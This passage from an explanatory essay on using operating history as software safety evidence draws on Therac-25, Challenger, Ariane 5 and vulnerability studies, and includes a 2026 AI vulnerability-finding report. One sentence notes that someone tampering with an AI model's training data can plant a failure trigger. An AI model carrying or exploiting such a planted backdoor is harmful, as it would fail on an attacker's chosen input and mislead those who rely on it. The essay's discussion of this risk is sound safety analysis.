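| 90% | 90 to 1 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 50% | 12 to 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 to 1 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 5% | 1.3 to 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | none |

The controllers had little to spare, so they lose SIL 2 as soon as the reporting probability drops below about 86%.

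Some sites will report failures more diligently than others. The formula still holds if the controllers fail at the same rate everywhere and q is an average weighted by each site's hours. Differences between kinds of failure are a bigger problem. Staff may call to complain about a frozen display but not notice a valve that closes two seconds late. If the safety concern is late closing, q has to be the probability that late closing is reported, even if frozen displays are reported reliably.

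### When nobody knows the reporting probability

Replacing an unknown q with a best guess can make the bound far too low. Suppose the plant's engineer thinks it equally likely that the old sites report 90% of failures or 5%. The average is 47.5%, which gives a bound of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This bound is far too low because the average ignores what the empty file suggests about reporting: if the controllers are bad and the file is still empty, the sites probably report only 5% of failures.

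She should instead average the two probabilities of an empty file, which gives 0.5 exp(−0.9rT) + 0.5 exp(−0.05rT). This average falls to 5% only when rT reaches about 46, and nearly all of that 5% comes from the second term, the pessimistic half of her opinion. The correct bound is therefore 46/T, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is seven times higher and too weak for any SIL.

A small doubt about reporting can even remove the bound. Suppose she is 95% sure that the sites report every failure, but allows a 5% chance that the manufacturer's reporting address has never worked. The chance of an empty file is then above 5% however bad the controllers are, so she can't exclude any failure rate with 95% confidence, even with a hundred times as many hours.

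She can avoid this problem by measuring q, or at least by finding a value it very probably exceeds. One way is to seed faults, which means causing failures on purpose and counting how many reach the file. If she arranges 20 failures at the old sites and reports of all 20 arrive, she can be 95% confident that q is at least 0.86, which barely keeps the controllers in SIL 2. If only 12 arrive, the lower limit is about 0.39 and the bound becomes 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. Each of these bounds now carries two 5% risks of error, one for q and one for the failure rate, so the overall confidence is only about 90%. The seeded failures also have to resemble real ones, and staff who know about the exercise will be unusually alert.

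### From the failure to the file

An assessor can count a failure only if it has a visible effect, somebody recognises that effect as a failure, that person reports it, and the report reaches the assessor. The reporting probability, q, is the product of the chances at each step. If each step has an 80% chance of going well, q is only 41%, so the assessor may learn of fewer than half the failures even when every step seems fairly reliable.

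To learn whether failures have visible effects, she can seed faults on a test bench and watch what an operator would see. A wrong calculation inside the controller may leave the valve in the right position most of the time, so the error would show up only in the controller's own logs.

Logs can also show whether people recognise failures. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad describe this for software that decides whether a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre is safe. Engineers log every decision and the data behind it, then use later events to work out what the right decision would have been. They cite an American field trial of warning systems in connected cars, the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, which recorded vehicle data ten times a second alongside video. Analysts could sort the record into valid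 alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and correct silences. Drivers would hardly ever report a missed alert, because without a warning or an accident they would not know that anything had gone wrong.

The method is limited because the software changes what happens next when it intervenes. A safe stop after braking, for example, doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually by simulation. Salako and Muhammad warn that such a reconstruction depends on the model and may not establish whether the intervention was needed.

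The best way to check whether people report the failures they recognise is to compare the reports with a second source. For the valve controllers, this might be repair invoices or orders for spare parts. If workshops had replaced even a few frozen controllers while the manufacturer's file stayed empty, the plant would know that controllers had failed and that the file was not a reliable record of failures. An auditor can check the last step by sending a test report from a site and tracing where it ends up, which may be a distributor's inbox or a database that classifies it as "user error".

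### How much goes unreported

Some of the best measurements of under-reporting come from medicine, where researchers have often compared voluntary reports with a more thorough search. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of adverse drug reactions covered 37 studies from 12 countries that looked for reactions by intensive methods and then counted how many had reached the ordinary reporting schemes. The median estimate of the share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

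The figure for medical devices is worse. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) cites a study by the US Congress's audit office, which the office's head described in testimony in 1989. The study found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. At the time, only manufacturers and importers had to report. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990.

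Neither figure transfers directly to valve controllers. A drug reaction can look like the disease being treated, whereas a stuck valve is fairly obvious, and the 1% figure covers trivial malfunctions as well as deaths. Still, a reporting probability of 6%, the median in the drug studies, would put the controllers' bound at 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. Treating an empty file as a complete record assumes that q is close to 100%, and the medical studies give no reason to assume that without checking.

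### The Therac-25 as a reporting failure

The history of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose software faults were discussed earlier, also shows how a dangerous fault can be missing from the record of one machine and then, for most of a year, from that of its successor.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were older accelerators with a computer added for convenience, and they kept the original hardware interlocks, circuits and mechanical stops that block the beam when the machine is in an unsafe state. For the Therac-25, AECL reused software from both but left out many of the interlocks and relied on software checks. The interlocks mattered because the machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment,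 and a metal filter absorbs most of the beam before it reaches the patient. If the machine fires at that current without the filter, the patient receives a massive overdose.

In March 1983 AECL produced a safety analysis of the Therac-25. According to Leveson and Turner, the analysis excluded any remaining software errors on the grounds that testing on a simulator and "under field conditions on teletherapy units" had reduced them. AECL thus treated prior use as a reason not to examine the software. The analysis also assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "computer selects wrong energy" without justifying the figure.

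The Therac-20 contained one of the software faults that killed patients on the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, where students learned radiotherapy on a Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Nobody could explain this until the physicist Frank Borger heard about the Therac-25 accidents and began to experiment. He found that students edited the treatment settings in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits triggered the same software fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits then kept the beam from starting. No patient was harmed, and nobody recognised the blown fuses as signs of a software error. A count of injuries on the Therac-20 therefore gave no information about how the same routines would behave on the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits. AECL's quality assurance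 manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 used Therac-20 routines.

The first known Therac-25 overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. A woman felt a "tremendous force of heat" and told the technician that he had burned her, but he said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A normal treatment gives about 200. He called AECL to ask whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later its engineers told him it could not. AECL later told the FDA that nobody had reported the accident to it before a lawsuit arrived in March 1986, "although some rather odd questions had been posed" by the physicist. According to the hospital, AECL was formally notified of the suit in November 1985.

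Seven weeks after Marietta, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did, and repeated this until the machine locked. The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. This time AECL investigated, but it could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a faulty switch, changed the switch and some software, and claimed that the machine was now safer "by at least five orders of magnitude". It admitted in its report to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. American users received a letter that told them to check a part's position by eye but did not mention that a patient had been injured.

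In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped reddening of the skin. The staff considered whether the slots in the machine's trays, her chemotherapy or her heating pad had caused it, and X-rayed the pad to compare its wires with the stripes. At the end of January they wrote to AECL, which replied with two pages of technical reasons why neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the damage, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries to other patients. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had also trusted the improvement of five orders of magnitude.

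The next accident happened in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, after the machine there had treated more than 500 patients over two years. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, quickly changed it to "e" for electrons and started the beam. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed, so she pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear that the patient was already trying to get off the table, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected the message to appear only during its own development work, and the hospital's manuals did not explain it. The operator had seen so many malfunction messages that she had stopped worrying about them. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

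AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day without reproducing the fault and suggested an electrical problem. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, says he asked whether anyone else had reported an overdose and was told that AECL knew of none. The machine went back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed a second patient, and both patients died of their injuries. After the second overdose, Hager and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and found that it depended on typing speed. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

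Every step between a failure and its record broke down at some point in this case. The most damaging breakdown was circular, because AECL cited the lack of other accidents as a reason to doubt each new one, and the accidents it doubted were then missing from the record it cited to the next hospital. A user who counted reported injuries in early March 1986 would have found none, although there had been three.

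Leveson and Turner caution that much of their account relies on letters and lawsuits, and that they could not investigate AECL's internal practices directly. Even on the most charitable reading, that nobody at AECL connected the cases, the company had no working procedure for following up reports of suspected accidents, so its statement that there had been no other accidents was very weak evidence.

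### Near misses read as proof of safety

The Therac-20's blown fuses were near misses that nobody understood. In other cases, an organisation records and discusses its near misses and decides they are reassuring.

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and was lost with all its crew. Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* summarises the inquiry's finding that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part, and that earlier incidents should have served as a warning. The 1969 flaw had been in the fleet for 37 years when the aircraft was lost.

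The Nimrod's safety case was completed in 2005, after nearly four years' work and at a cost of more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that it missed the key dangers. The people who wrote it widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the inquiry called the work "archaeological". The writers dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, and did not look for ways in which it might not be. According to passages that Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces, a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

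Thirty years of flying was real evidence of how often the aircraft had caught fire. But it also led people to assume that the aircraft was safe, and that assumption weakened the search for hazards, the one thing that could have corrected it. The probability that an organisation reports a problem can change. People who believe a machine is safe are less likely to see a fuel leak as a sign of danger, so confidence in a clean record can make later records less trustworthy.

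The Space Shuttle is a starker case, because the near misses affected the same part that later failed. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets. Physics Today reported that two NASA engineers had urged a redesign of the joint in 1977, after tests showed a gap opening under pressure, and that NASA rejected their judgement. By 1985 O-ring problems were regular, including severe erosion on a launch at 53 °F. In January 1986 a seal failed and the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

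In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean losing about one Shuttle in 300 years of daily launches. The flight record gave the managers' figure little support. Before the accident, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the chance of loss were 1 in 100 per flight, the Shuttle would still have had a 79% chance of completing those 24 flights, so the clean record favoured the managers' figure over the engineers' by less than 1.3 to 1.

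NASA had better evidence from the O-rings but misread it. On one flight, erosion cut a third of the way into a ring's radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman rejected this use of the term. A bridge with a safety factor of three should carry three times the expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any cracking. *Feynman’s Challenger appendix* (2010) quotes his conclusion that erosion and leakage of hot gas were "not what the design expected" and were therefore warnings. Nobody understood what controlled the depth of the erosion, so nobody could say that it would stop at a third on the next flight. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* describes his comparison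 with Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

If engineers know why a safety margin exists and what uses it up, they can use a series of partial failures to estimate how far they are from a complete one. NASA lacked this knowledge about the Shuttle's seal, so its officials should not have been reassured that the seal held. Without such knowledge, engineers should count a near miss as a failure of the part, whatever happened to the vehicle. For the valve controllers, if the valve stuck and an operator closed it by hand, the record should count that as a failed demand, even though the plant came to no harm.

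### What happens when the record lacks detail

A record can count every failure correctly but include little detail about each one. Salako and Muhammad (2026) work out how much is lost when that detail is missing. Their example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). A coarse record gives only the total number of failures, while a detailed one gives the number of each type.

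Their assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference and starts 90% confident that the monitor fails less often than about once in 9 billion decisions. As long as no failures occur, the coarse and detailed records lead to the same result, since there is nothing to classify.

After a single failure, how much more evidence an assessor needs depends heavily on whether she knows the type of failure. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in some limit on its failure probability, and then fails once. With the coarse record, which omits the type, she regains 95% confidence after roughly 10 billion more correct decisions. If she knows the type, and can also argue that neither type has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, she needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. If she can defend a minimum only for the combined probability of the two types,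 no number of correct decisions is enough.

An assessor who knows what kind of failure occurred can end up less confident in a monitor than one who knows only that it failed. Nearly all of a good monitor's rare failures might be needless interventions, and almost none might be missed dangers. If so, a monitor that has missed a danger is probably not a good one. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred cannot take this possibility into account, because her calculation treats any failure as equally compatible with a good monitor. If an assessor who knows the kind of failure cannot rule out that a good monitor would never miss a danger, a single miss permanently destroys her confidence.

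The coarse calculation is therefore too optimistic, even though it uses a method designed to be pessimistic. The guarantee of conservative Bayesian inference holds only for the evidence the assessor puts into it. Salako and Muhammad suggest that an assessor who has only the coarse record should calculate the confidence for every combination of failure types that could make up the total, and use the lowest. For example, two failures of unknown type could be two false positives, two false negatives or one of each.

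The numbers are illustrative, and the authors have not tied them to the accident rate of a real car. Their reassuring result for failure-free records also assumes that the count of zero is correct. They leave uncertain counts, wrong labels and unobservable failures to future work, so the result does not cover cases where failures are unlikely to be reported. It is still relevant to how the valve controllers' manufacturer should design its report form. A single box marked "failed" is enough while there are no failures to report. But after the first report, the plant's staff will want to know whether the valve stuck open or closed, and by then the operator may have restarted the controller and erased the only evidence.

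## Does the record still count in a new setting or under attack?

Even if the valve controllers' file of failure reports is complete and the plant installs the same hardware and program, the plant may run at a higher pressure than the old sites, or start up and shut down far more often. The value of the 3.5 million hours as safety evidence then depends on premise 2, that the new use is like the old one.

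### Why a failure rate belongs to a component and its setting

A component's overall probability of failure is the average of its probabilities of failure on different classes of input, weighted by each class's share of use. Those probabilities depend on the component, but the shares depend on the setting.

A hypothetical controller fails on one in a million routine demands and one in a hundred demands of a rarer kind, such as a pressure spike during start-up. At its old sites, 0.1% of demands are of the rarer kind, so its overall probability of failure per demand is 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 10⁻², or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ (one in 91,000). A new plant starts up far more often, so 10% of its demands are of this kind. The probability of failure there is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in 1,000, which is 91 times higher even though the code is the same. The controller meets SIL 4 at the old sites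 but just misses SIL 3 at the new plant.

A clean record would give no warning of this. Only about ten of the first 10,000 demands at the old sites would be of the rare kind, so the controller would have a 90% chance of handling all 10,000 correctly. If it did, the zero-failure bound would put the probability of failure below 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. That bound holds for the old sites, but the actual probability of failure at the plant is more than three times the bound.

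If the manufacturer recorded how many demands fell into each class, the plant can correct for the difference. In the worst case consistent with the clean record, all the faults lie in the class whose share of use grows the most, so the bound must rise by the same factor as that share. Rare demands are 100 times more common at the plant, which raises the bound from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.03, in the SIL 1 band. Counting only the rare demands gives the same result, because ten successes support an upper bound of only about 0.3 on their failure probability, and rare demands make up a tenth of the plant's total. If the new setting contains a class of input that the old one never produced, the record places no limit on how often the component fails on that class.

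### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 received this kind of input on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to equipment that had worked on Ariane 4.

The rocket carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside as a backup. Each had motion sensors and a computer that worked out the rocket's attitude and velocity. Their design, especially the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

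The fault was in a routine that Ariane 5 did not need in flight. Before launch, the routine aligns the unit by working out which way is down and which way is north, assuming the rocket is standing still. The engineers of the earlier Arianes let it run for 50 seconds after the units switched to flight mode, so that launch controllers who halted the countdown in its last seconds could resume it without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the rocket would have common software with Ariane 4. The Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. The routine therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of Ariane 5's flight.

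During that time it calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might overflow and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose path during the first 40 seconds kept the number well below the limit. But Ariane 5 accelerates harder at first, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast.

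The backup unit's conversion overflowed 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence, and its computer shut down. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore off its boosters, and the self-destruct system fired. Both units' hardware was still working, but their specification required the processor to stop after any software exception because the designers had random hardware failures in mind. A second unit protects well against those failures, but not against a software fault when both units run the same program on the same inputs.

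The project had two good opportunities to find the fault on the ground. The first was when the supplier tested the unit itself. Those tests were rigorous about environmental conditions but never included Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's specification, so nobody asked the supplier to test against them.

The second opportunity was a facility that simulated complete flights. The project originally planned to connect the real units to it and feed them artificial sensor signals, but in 1992 it decided to use software models of the units instead. One reason was that the units should already count as fully qualified. There were also three technical reasons. The electronics could not generate precise enough signals, the simulation ran in 6-millisecond steps while the units worked in 1-millisecond steps, and engineers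 could simulate a unit's failure only with a model. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification or previous use on Ariane 4 had validated critical equipment. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

Schäbe and Braband attribute the reduced testing to a qualitative proven-in-use argument. Their count of 116 Ariane 4 missions runs to 2003, so the record was shorter when Ariane 5 failed in June 1996. No Ariane 4 flight could drive the horizontal bias past the limit, so even a thousand successful flights would not have tested the software on the input that destroyed Ariane 5.

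The Board found that the Ariane 5 programme had assumed software was correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended assuming it faulty until shown to be correct. It also asked engineers to list every assumption the code makes about the values it receives and to check each against the limits of the equipment. Anyone reusing a program can do this if they have the code and its documents, even without knowing where the faults are. In its response, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to act on all the recommendations, including those to switch off the alignment routine after lift-off and to run real trajectories on the units' electronics.

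### How alike must the two settings be?

Everyone agrees that Ariane 5 was too different from Ariane 4. Engineers disagree about how much difference the argument from prior use can tolerate.

Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs to be "identical" in both uses, and they stress that a similar distribution is not enough. Their example is a program with a maintenance mode that lets a technician inspect its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and while in it the program routinely fails to perform its normal function. The supplier leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history because common sense suggests that they are not operation, and a customer who wants to reuse the program may never have heard of the mode. If the combination that triggers it occasionally occurs in the customer's application, the program will fail each time,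 even though the inputs otherwise match the historical ones.

The example shows that a small mismatch can matter, but its effect is limited. Suppose the new setting has the same distribution of inputs as the old one except for one demand in 1,000. At worst, the component fails on every unfamiliar demand, so its probability of failure rises by at most 0.001. That increase is negligible for a SIL 1 claim, which allows up to one failure in ten demands, but it could use up the whole allowance for a SIL 3 claim, which is one in 1,000. Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement is therefore too strict for modest claims but close to right for demanding ones, where the mismatch must be far smaller than the failure probability the engineer wants to claim.

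An engineer also has to know which inputs affect the software. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a moderately critical application that had no need to know its location. Its developer had explicitly tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A comparison of the old and new settings would have left out the strength of GPS reception, because nobody knew that it mattered.

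Schäbe and Braband require only that each copy of the component work in an environment typical of its kind of use, including the changes that normally occur there, and that these environments be similar to one another. They leave it to assessors to check this. Engineers could meet this requirement, but Schäbe and Braband give no measure of similarity. Two chemical plants might look alike to an assessor and still differ in one demand in 1,000.

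Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, took the strictest position in a 2013 exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list. She argued that any change in the environment, the controlled system, the hardware or the software invalidates all previous experience unless someone can prove that the change will not lead to an accident, and she does not accept a statistical argument as proof. Ladkin replied that Ariane 5 does not discredit the statistical method, because Ariane 5's inputs had no overlap with the historical ones and the method explicitly excludes such cases.

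Leveson's rule would exclude almost any use of a service record, since every new site differs in some way. Her examples are more persuasive. She cites NASA data from real aircraft in which software errors came in bursts, apparently when an aircraft flew close to a boundary value in the program. She also recalls a study of a widely used operating system in which degrading hardware behaved oddly and overwhelmed the software's error-handling routines, so software errors seemed to precede hardware failures. In both cases the physical surroundings determined the software's inputs, and for a while most of those inputs were troublesome. The valve controllers could have the same problem if the plant has older pressure sensors than the sites in the record, even if the processes are otherwise identical.

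An engineer can try to calculate how the difference between two settings affects reliability, rather than judge whether the settings are alike enough. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, starts from a worst-case limit on a program's failure rate and adjusts it for the change in how often each segment of the code runs. If the new setting runs a segment ten times as often, a fault in that segment has roughly ten times as many chances to cause a failure. In some cases the method yields a maximum failure rate that holds for any change of setting.

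In the same mailing-list exchange, Bishop said that, if the method's assumptions hold, a switch to a radically different setting can raise the failure rate enormously. But under the same assumptions, the adjusted rate can be insensitive even to drastic changes if testers have deliberately exercised all parts of the code fairly. Ordinary operation doesn't provide such even coverage, though operation in several different settings comes closer. For the plant, the 3.5 million hours would therefore be stronger evidence if the 200 controllers had worked in ten industries than if they had all worked in one.

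Ariane 5 also shows how a count of executed code can mislead. The alignment routine ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off on both Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, so its code segments ran about as often on each rocket, but the values they processed were different. An engineer who relies on execution rates therefore also has to check the range of values, as the Inquiry Board recommended.

### Partial credit for the old record

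Assessors often either reuse the record from an old setting in full or discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose giving it partial credit. They consider a driverless car that has operated in one city through autumn and winter and will continue, unchanged, through spring and summer. The roads stay the same, but the frequency of rain, darkness, glare and heavy traffic changes.

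They count driving in scenarios, each of which is a sequence of events around the car. The car has one unknown probability of failure per scenario in winter and another in summer. The assessor states three beliefs:

- She is 80% confident that the winter probability is at most 1 in 10,000.
- She is also 80% confident that the summer probability is at most 1 in 10,000.
- She is 90% confident that the summer probability is no higher than the winter one.

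The last belief is that a new setting, or a changed component, is at least as safe as the old one (a "no-worse-than" claim). In the example, she bases it on adverse scenarios making up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. Given these beliefs, conservative Bayesian inference then finds the lowest possible confidence that the summer probability is below 1 in 1,000.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the published confidence is 84.4% with no winter evidence and about 89.9% if the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one. They also find that the benefit levels off at a ceiling set by the assessor's starting beliefs and the limit she wants to claim. This is plausible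 because the winter record bears on summer only through the claim that the car is no worse in summer than in winter, and winter driving cannot remove her doubt about that claim.

The percentages and scenario counts in the example are illustrative, and no real car produced the record. The paper also omits the proof of its theorem, and its published confidence levels appear too high. The prior below fits all three of the assessor's beliefs, and its effect is easy to calculate by hand.

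| Weight in the prior | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Chance of 1,000 clean winter and 200 clean summer scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.887 |
| 10% | certain to fail | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.819 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | the same as in winter | 0.301 |

The claim about summer is true in the first two rows. Multiplying each weight by its chance gives a total of 0.621 for these rows and 0.112 for the other two, so the assessor's confidence is 0.621/0.733, or 84.7%. The paper's figure of 89.9% therefore can't be the lowest possible confidence, unless the calculation used a further assumption that the paper does not state. Without any winter evidence, the lowest confidence is 82.7%, but the paper gives 84.4%.

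The corrected figures leave the relative weight of old and new evidence about the same. On these figures, 1,000 winter scenarios raise the assessor's confidence by two percentage points, as would about 160 extra summer scenarios. But her confidence now reaches a lower peak, about 86% after some 2,200 winter scenarios, and then falls. It falls because a car that fails once in 10,000 scenarios should eventually fail in winter. As the clean winter record grows, it increasingly favors the third row of the table, a car that never fails in winter and is too dangerous in summer. An assessor who wants to rely on a long record from the old setting therefore needs a stronger reason to believe that the new setting is no worse.

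That reason is hard to supply because a comparison of adverse scenarios covers only the conditions that someone thought to list as adverse. Ariane 5's engineers believed that the horizontal bias had a large margin of safety, so they probably would not have listed fast horizontal flight.

### When someone chooses the input

All these methods assume that inputs arrive without regard to whether they cause failures. An attacker looks for an input that causes a failure and then sends it as often as he likes. Its frequency in normal use no longer matters. An attacker who knows the trigger for one of the 5,000-year faults in Adams's IBM data can set it off today. Ladkin and Littlewood make a similar point about the maintenance mode. A malicious insider who knows the combination could keep the software from doing its job almost continually. (Someone who tampers with an AI model's training data can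 even plant the trigger himself.)

Operating hours are a poor measure of exposure to attack, because a program may run for decades without anyone trying to break it. The relevant measure is how much effort skilled people have put into looking for vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker can exploit), but hardly anyone records that.

For ordinary faults, age is usually a good sign, because users find the most troublesome ones first and the maker removes them. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) tested whether vulnerabilities follow the same pattern. They matched the release dates of 700 versions of 38 popular software packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers, with vulnerabilities disclosed between 1999 and early 2008. If vulnerabilities behaved like ordinary faults, people would find them fastest just after a release, when the easiest ones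 to find are still there.

Clark and colleagues found the reverse. In 62% of the releases, the first vulnerability took longer to appear than the second did after the first. The median wait for the first was 110 days. They call this initial period a honeymoon, and reused code shortened it. The ratio of the first wait to the second was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was new to the release as when it came from an earlier version. Most of the first vulnerabilities (77%) also affected earlier versions. Some releases had no honeymoon. On the day Windows 7 came out, it proved vulnerable to several viruses written for Windows XP.

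The study's explanation is that attackers take time to learn a system, and reused code gives them a head start. The 77% figure does not establish this, because if most of a release is old code, most of its vulnerabilities will be old even if attackers have learned nothing. The difference in the ratios is better evidence. But the study had no direct observations of attackers, so its data can't separate the effect of their familiarity with the code from that of a growing interest in the product.

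*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) covers 15 releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long given priority to security, over 7.5 years. At least 61% of the code in the last release had not changed since the first one studied, and 62% of the 140 vulnerabilities reported during the period were already present in that first release. The old code thus had about its proportional share of the vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities in the first release had survived an extensive security audit shortly before the study period began, and half of them took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

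Age did help eventually. Reports of the oldest vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that people had found about 68% of them by the end of the study, which would leave roughly 40 still in the code. Ozment and Schechter warn that the number of reports depends on how many people are looking and how skilled they are, and they had no data on either. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both OpenBSD and Firefox became less vulnerable with time, though newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

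These findings are consistent if the improvement comes from people finding and repairing vulnerabilities. A program may gain little security from ten years of use alone, but it probably gains a lot if experts spend those years attacking and repairing it, at least against attackers who search in the same way as those experts.

In 2026 a new search method found software vulnerabilities that earlier searches had missed. Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Many were 10 or 20 years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, since patched. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* mentions a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. Anthropic restricted access to the model to about 50 organisations, many of them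 suppliers of critical infrastructure.

The OpenBSD bug that was 27 years old in 2026 dates from about 1999, so it was present for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and for two decades afterward, in a system known for its security. Its age is strong evidence that a long period without a discovery does not prove that no bugs remain. It is weaker evidence about old software in general, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in its model's reputation and a list of the oldest finds doesn't show how many old programs the model searched without finding anything.

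A record of resisting attack therefore depends on the attackers' tools as well as on the program. If a new tool makes it much easier to search for flaws, years of earlier resistance become much weaker evidence, even though neither the program nor its normal use has changed.

If the old sites kept their valve controllers off every network and the plant plans to connect its own, the 3.5 million hours included little or no exposure to attack. The plant's engineers should ask the manufacturer who has tried to break into the controller, for how long, how recently and with what tools. They should also find out who will be able to send it commands, because an attacker has to reach the controller to choose its inputs. If these inquiries turn up a vulnerability, the manufacturer will have to patch the program, and the record will then describe an earlier version.

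## Does the record survive a change to the component?

Suppose the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in the valve controller's network code and issues a patch that changes a dozen lines. The 3.5 million hours in the record come from an earlier version, so Premise 1, that the component is the same as the one in the record, is now false. The plant's engineers have to decide how much evidence the record still provides that the patched controller is safe.

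### Starting again from zero

On the strictest view, the record is worth nothing after a change, because IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. The 200 controllers together run for about 1.75 million hours a year, so after the patch they would need about 21 months without a failure to support SIL 2 again with 95% confidence. If the manufacturer issued a patch every year, the record would never support SIL 2, because a year without failures would only bound the failure rate at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band.

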